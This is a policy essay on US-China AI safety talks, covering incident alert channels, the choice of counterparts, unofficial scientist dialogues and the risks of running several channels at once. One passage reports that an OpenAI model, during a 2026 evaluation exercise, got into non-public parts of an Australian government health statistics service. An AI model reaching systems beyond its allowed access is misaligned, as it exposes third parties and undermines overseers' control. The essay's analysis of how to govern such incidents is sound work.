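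- 25 and 26 September: after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced the dialogue, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.
- 10 November: Bessent said the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

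Both governments had promised a further exchange by the end of November, but by early December neither appears to have announced a separate round. The Chinese readout of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November records Xi's call for more communication on AI safety but does not mention a round. Officials may count the summit itself as the promised exchange, since Bessent had linked the two, or they may have met privately.

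If the summit was the round of talks, it did not go into much detail. The leaders met for an hour and also covered trade and Taiwan. Trump told NBC News afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish newspaper's summary of a Reuters report.

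By comparison, the Board of Trade, which the two leaders created in May to negotiate tariff cuts, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Ng reports that China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week and said a working group on farm goods would meet soon. A similar notice about AI would have been easy to publish, so its absence is modest evidence that no full round of AI talks took place.

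### Who would send an alert, and when

Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue. China has not publicly named a lead, though He Lifeng is the obvious candidate because he already negotiates with Bessent. Bessent has said that either government should quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel, what counted as serious or what should happen after an alert.

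A recent case shows why the threshold matters. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The American government might reasonably see no reason to tell China, because the computers belonged to a third country and the harm seems to have been small. But if a model got into a Chinese ministry's systems in the same way, the ministry's security staff could easily take it for an American attack, and an alert would be very useful. The American government could send one only if the company told it first.

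Graylin and colleagues describe a partial solution that participants in a World AI Conference session proposed in July. The two countries could keep their own laws and agree only on a list of incident types, a reporting format and thresholds. The participants modeled this on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which American and Soviet warships used agreed signals and kept out of each other's way. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review the agreement, so the people discussing a near-collision could act to prevent another. An AI channel would need staff with similar influence over companies.

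Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariff cuts and the trade truce will probably take up much of the meeting. The most useful news about AI would be the name of a Chinese lead, a date for a meeting of technical staff, or a published definition of an incident.

### Finding someone with both knowledge and power

Sheehan advises American officials to choose a Chinese counterpart by topic. He recommends the CAC for talks on mandatory testing. For AI policy in general he recommends the NDRC, partly because He Lifeng used to run it. If the foreign ministry leads instead, he would prefer its arms control department, which now coordinates the ministry's work on AI, to the regional department that ran the Geneva talks. He admits that the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, and that powerful officials often don't have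 the experience or the wish to talk. China will also have a say in whom it sends.

Asia Society doubts that choosing the right ministry is enough. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which the people who know how to test frontier models have to rely on others, who lack that knowledge, to give orders. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, can test American models but cannot stop their release, and China's laboratories are in much the same position. Asia Society expects one or two years of work to produce a set of narrow technical exchanges under political supervision rather than a single treaty.

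The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different aims for the talks. Sheehan thinks that each country's own rules will matter more than any bilateral deal, and that the talks are mainly useful for comparing risks and test methods. Engineers without authority can do that well. Asia Society wants results that both governments can enforce, and the engineers need a superior who can issue orders to achieve those.

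Whoever attends the talks, biological misuse looks like the best place to start. Graylin thought that proposals about losing control of AI would make little progress, and suggested starting with criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. Asia Society also expects early steps to cover cybersecurity and biological misuse, because both governments already recognise those risks. It thinks biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject for technical exchange, since neither government wants such knowledge to spread. It warns that cyberattacks are more sensitive because of Chinese hacking of American infrastructure and American fears about stolen technology. The American test of models' hacking abilities will also be secret, so CAISI could hardly share it.

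Access to models could still cause trouble. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system's safety without access to it, and American officials may hear that as a request for American technology.

### What unofficial contacts have produced

The best-known unofficial channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Western and Chinese scientists that began in 2023. Participants at a March 2024 meeting in Beijing proposed red lines for AI. They said, for example, that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. According to Asia Society, the Chinese signatories of the dialogues' statements include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University.

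Six months later, a Chinese standards committee under the CAC published its first AI Safety Governance Framework, and the 2025 version covers both loss of control and misuse for weapons. The timing is consistent with the scientists having influenced the drafters, but the drafters could have got the ideas elsewhere. China had already signed the Bletchley Declaration, a November 2023 statement by 28 countries and the European Union that raised similar worries. The dialogues probably made these concerns more respectable in China, but nothing in the public record connects the dialogues to any particular rule.

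There is better evidence of foreign influence on the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. According to Sheehan, foreign experts told the Chinese that China would need an institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese specialists who cared about safety then used this to press their government for one. The result was CnAISDA, an association of existing institutions, which launched in Paris in February 2025.

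This is a small-scale example of the mechanism Adler and Evangelista describe. Foreigners gave allies in China an argument, and the allies got an official response, though a weaker one than they had wanted. CnAISDA isn't formally part of the government and doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do. Sheehan has heard that it comes under the NDRC, which would at least give its members a route to powerful officials. The network's first meeting went ahead in November 2024 without China.

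The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers. Asia Society says American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with this group of Chinese experts. If so, they have neglected one of their easiest channels for talks.

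Contacts between companies have produced fewer known results. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. The Chinese participants came mainly from universities and state-backed institutes, and the largest Chinese AI companies did not attend. No official action is known to have followed the meetings.

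In May 2024 the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the same voluntary safety commitments in Seoul as OpenAI and Google. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made similar promises through an industry alliance linked to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The similarity suggests that the Chinese drafters had read the Seoul text, but they could have done that without any talks.

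### Counting the channels

Suppose an American laboratory discovers a dangerous flaw that Chinese models probably share. Three channels could carry a warning to someone in China who can act: the official incident channel, a scientist in the safety dialogues, and an engineer who knows people at Alibaba. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of delivering the warning in time, the chance that all three fail is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 66 per cent, more than twice that of a single channel.

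The channels are unlikely to be independent, because the same event can close all of them. Suppose Chinese security officials forbid contact with Americans half the time, and each of three channels works with probability 0.6 when they allow it. Each channel still succeeds 30 per cent of the time overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 47 per cent. Two independent channels would give 51 per cent. If one official decided whether any message got through, three channels would be no better than one, and the chance would be 30 per cent.

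Channels probably fail together most often when they are most needed. After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, China shut several official channels within days. An unofficial channel is therefore most valuable if it doesn't need the same permissions as the official one. In a crisis, scientists who already know each other and can call each other may be more useful than a second committee of officials.

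Extra channels also carry more false alarms. If each has a 5 per cent chance of delivering one in a given year, three independent channels have a 14 per cent chance of delivering at least one. A government that acted only when two channels agreed would cut the false alarms to less than 1 per cent, but it would also cut the share of real warnings it acted on from 66 per cent to 22 per cent. These figures are invented, but the trade-off between false alarms and missed warnings is real. A single official channel that delivered two-thirds of real warnings would catch about as many as the three weak ones together.

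### How extra channels go wrong

A counterpart may have no authority to speak for their government. In October 1962, American officials treated a KGB officer's unofficial terms as confirmation of Khrushchev's offer, although the officer apparently had no instructions to propose them. Similarly, a CnAISDA scientist could sincerely say that China would accept joint testing but be unable to make it happen.

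Different channels can also carry contradictory messages. In September, Chinese officials could read one report that Bessent was about to lead AI talks and another that no AI meeting was planned. Both may have been accurate, because AI came up at a meeting about trade. But an official in Beijing might have concluded that Washington was backing out. On 19 November, Trump spoke against controls on AI, but in an interview he favoured minimal guardrails.

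A government with several contacts in another government may be tempted to seek better terms from one than it got from another. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, was negotiating missile limits with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, without telling the official American delegation. When Soviet negotiators raised one of the same points with that delegation, Kissinger suspected Moscow of trying to get better terms there.

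Beijing has a similar opportunity now. Graylin says his Chinese contacts most often asked for Washington to take companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. The Commerce Department chairs the committee that manages one of the most important lists, while the Treasury leads the AI talks. Chinese negotiators could offer Bessent cooperation on safety in return for removals, and separately warn Commerce that the Treasury's demands endanger trade. They might win a concession, but officials who feel bypassed can retaliate. Bessent would need CAISI's testers for any serious technical exchange, and they work for his rival, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. AsiaOne reports that on 20 November Bessent played down their differences and said everyone was committed to Trump's instructions. American officials would also risk retaliation if they encouraged the NDRC to oppose China's commerce ministry.

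Moderates can be the ones who suffer most. In 2007 Iran arrested Hossein Mousavian, who had negotiated with Europeans over its nuclear programme, and accused him of spying, though the judiciary later cleared him of that charge. In January 2021 American prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, with hiding his ties to China, but dropped the case a year later. The accusations about the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, whether or not they are true, have probably made American executives more careful about Chinese contacts. China's foreign ministry calls the spying claims groundless.

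A foreigner can reduce the danger by letting a sympathetic expert take credit for an idea at home and by not praising that person in public. Meetings that both governments know about are also safer than secret ones, even though people speak less freely at them.

### A checklist for matching a topic to a counterpart

Before asking for a meeting, an official or expert can work through these questions.

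1. What should the talks produce? Engineers can agree on a test method, but only someone who commands or licenses others can promise a limit.
2. Which body would have to act on the result, and will it be in the room? If not, can the counterpart reach it, and how quickly? For a warning, the answer needs to be in hours.
3. Does the counterpart's own government know about the contact, and could it harm them?
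4. What are other agencies on one's own side telling the same country this week?
5. If an official crisis closed every government channel, would this one still work?

Most of the Chinese entries in the table follow Sheehan. The American entries are best guesses based on the powers that Asia Society describes. Either government could assign the work differently.

| Topic | Chinese counterpart | American counterpart | Likely obstacle |
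|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | The CAC and its standards committee | CAISI, with a White House official | CAISI cannot block a release, and the CAC has little practice with foreign officials |
| AI policy as a whole | The NDRC | The Treasury, while Bessent leads | The Treasury has few staff for AI |
| Where AI science is heading | MOST | The White House science office | Neither has much direct say over binding rules |
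| AI in industry | MIIT | Commerce's standards institute | Talks may turn into a trade dispute |
| Nuclear and biological misuse | No clear owner; the CAC's standards committee has listed the risks | The Energy Department | Much of the American testing is secret |
| Warnings of AI incidents | Not public; perhaps the national cyber emergency team | Not public | No published threshold |
| Military AI | The Central Military Commission | The Defense Department | Diplomats cannot commit either army |
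| Global rules | The foreign ministry's arms control department | The State Department | The foreign ministry cannot direct China's regulators |
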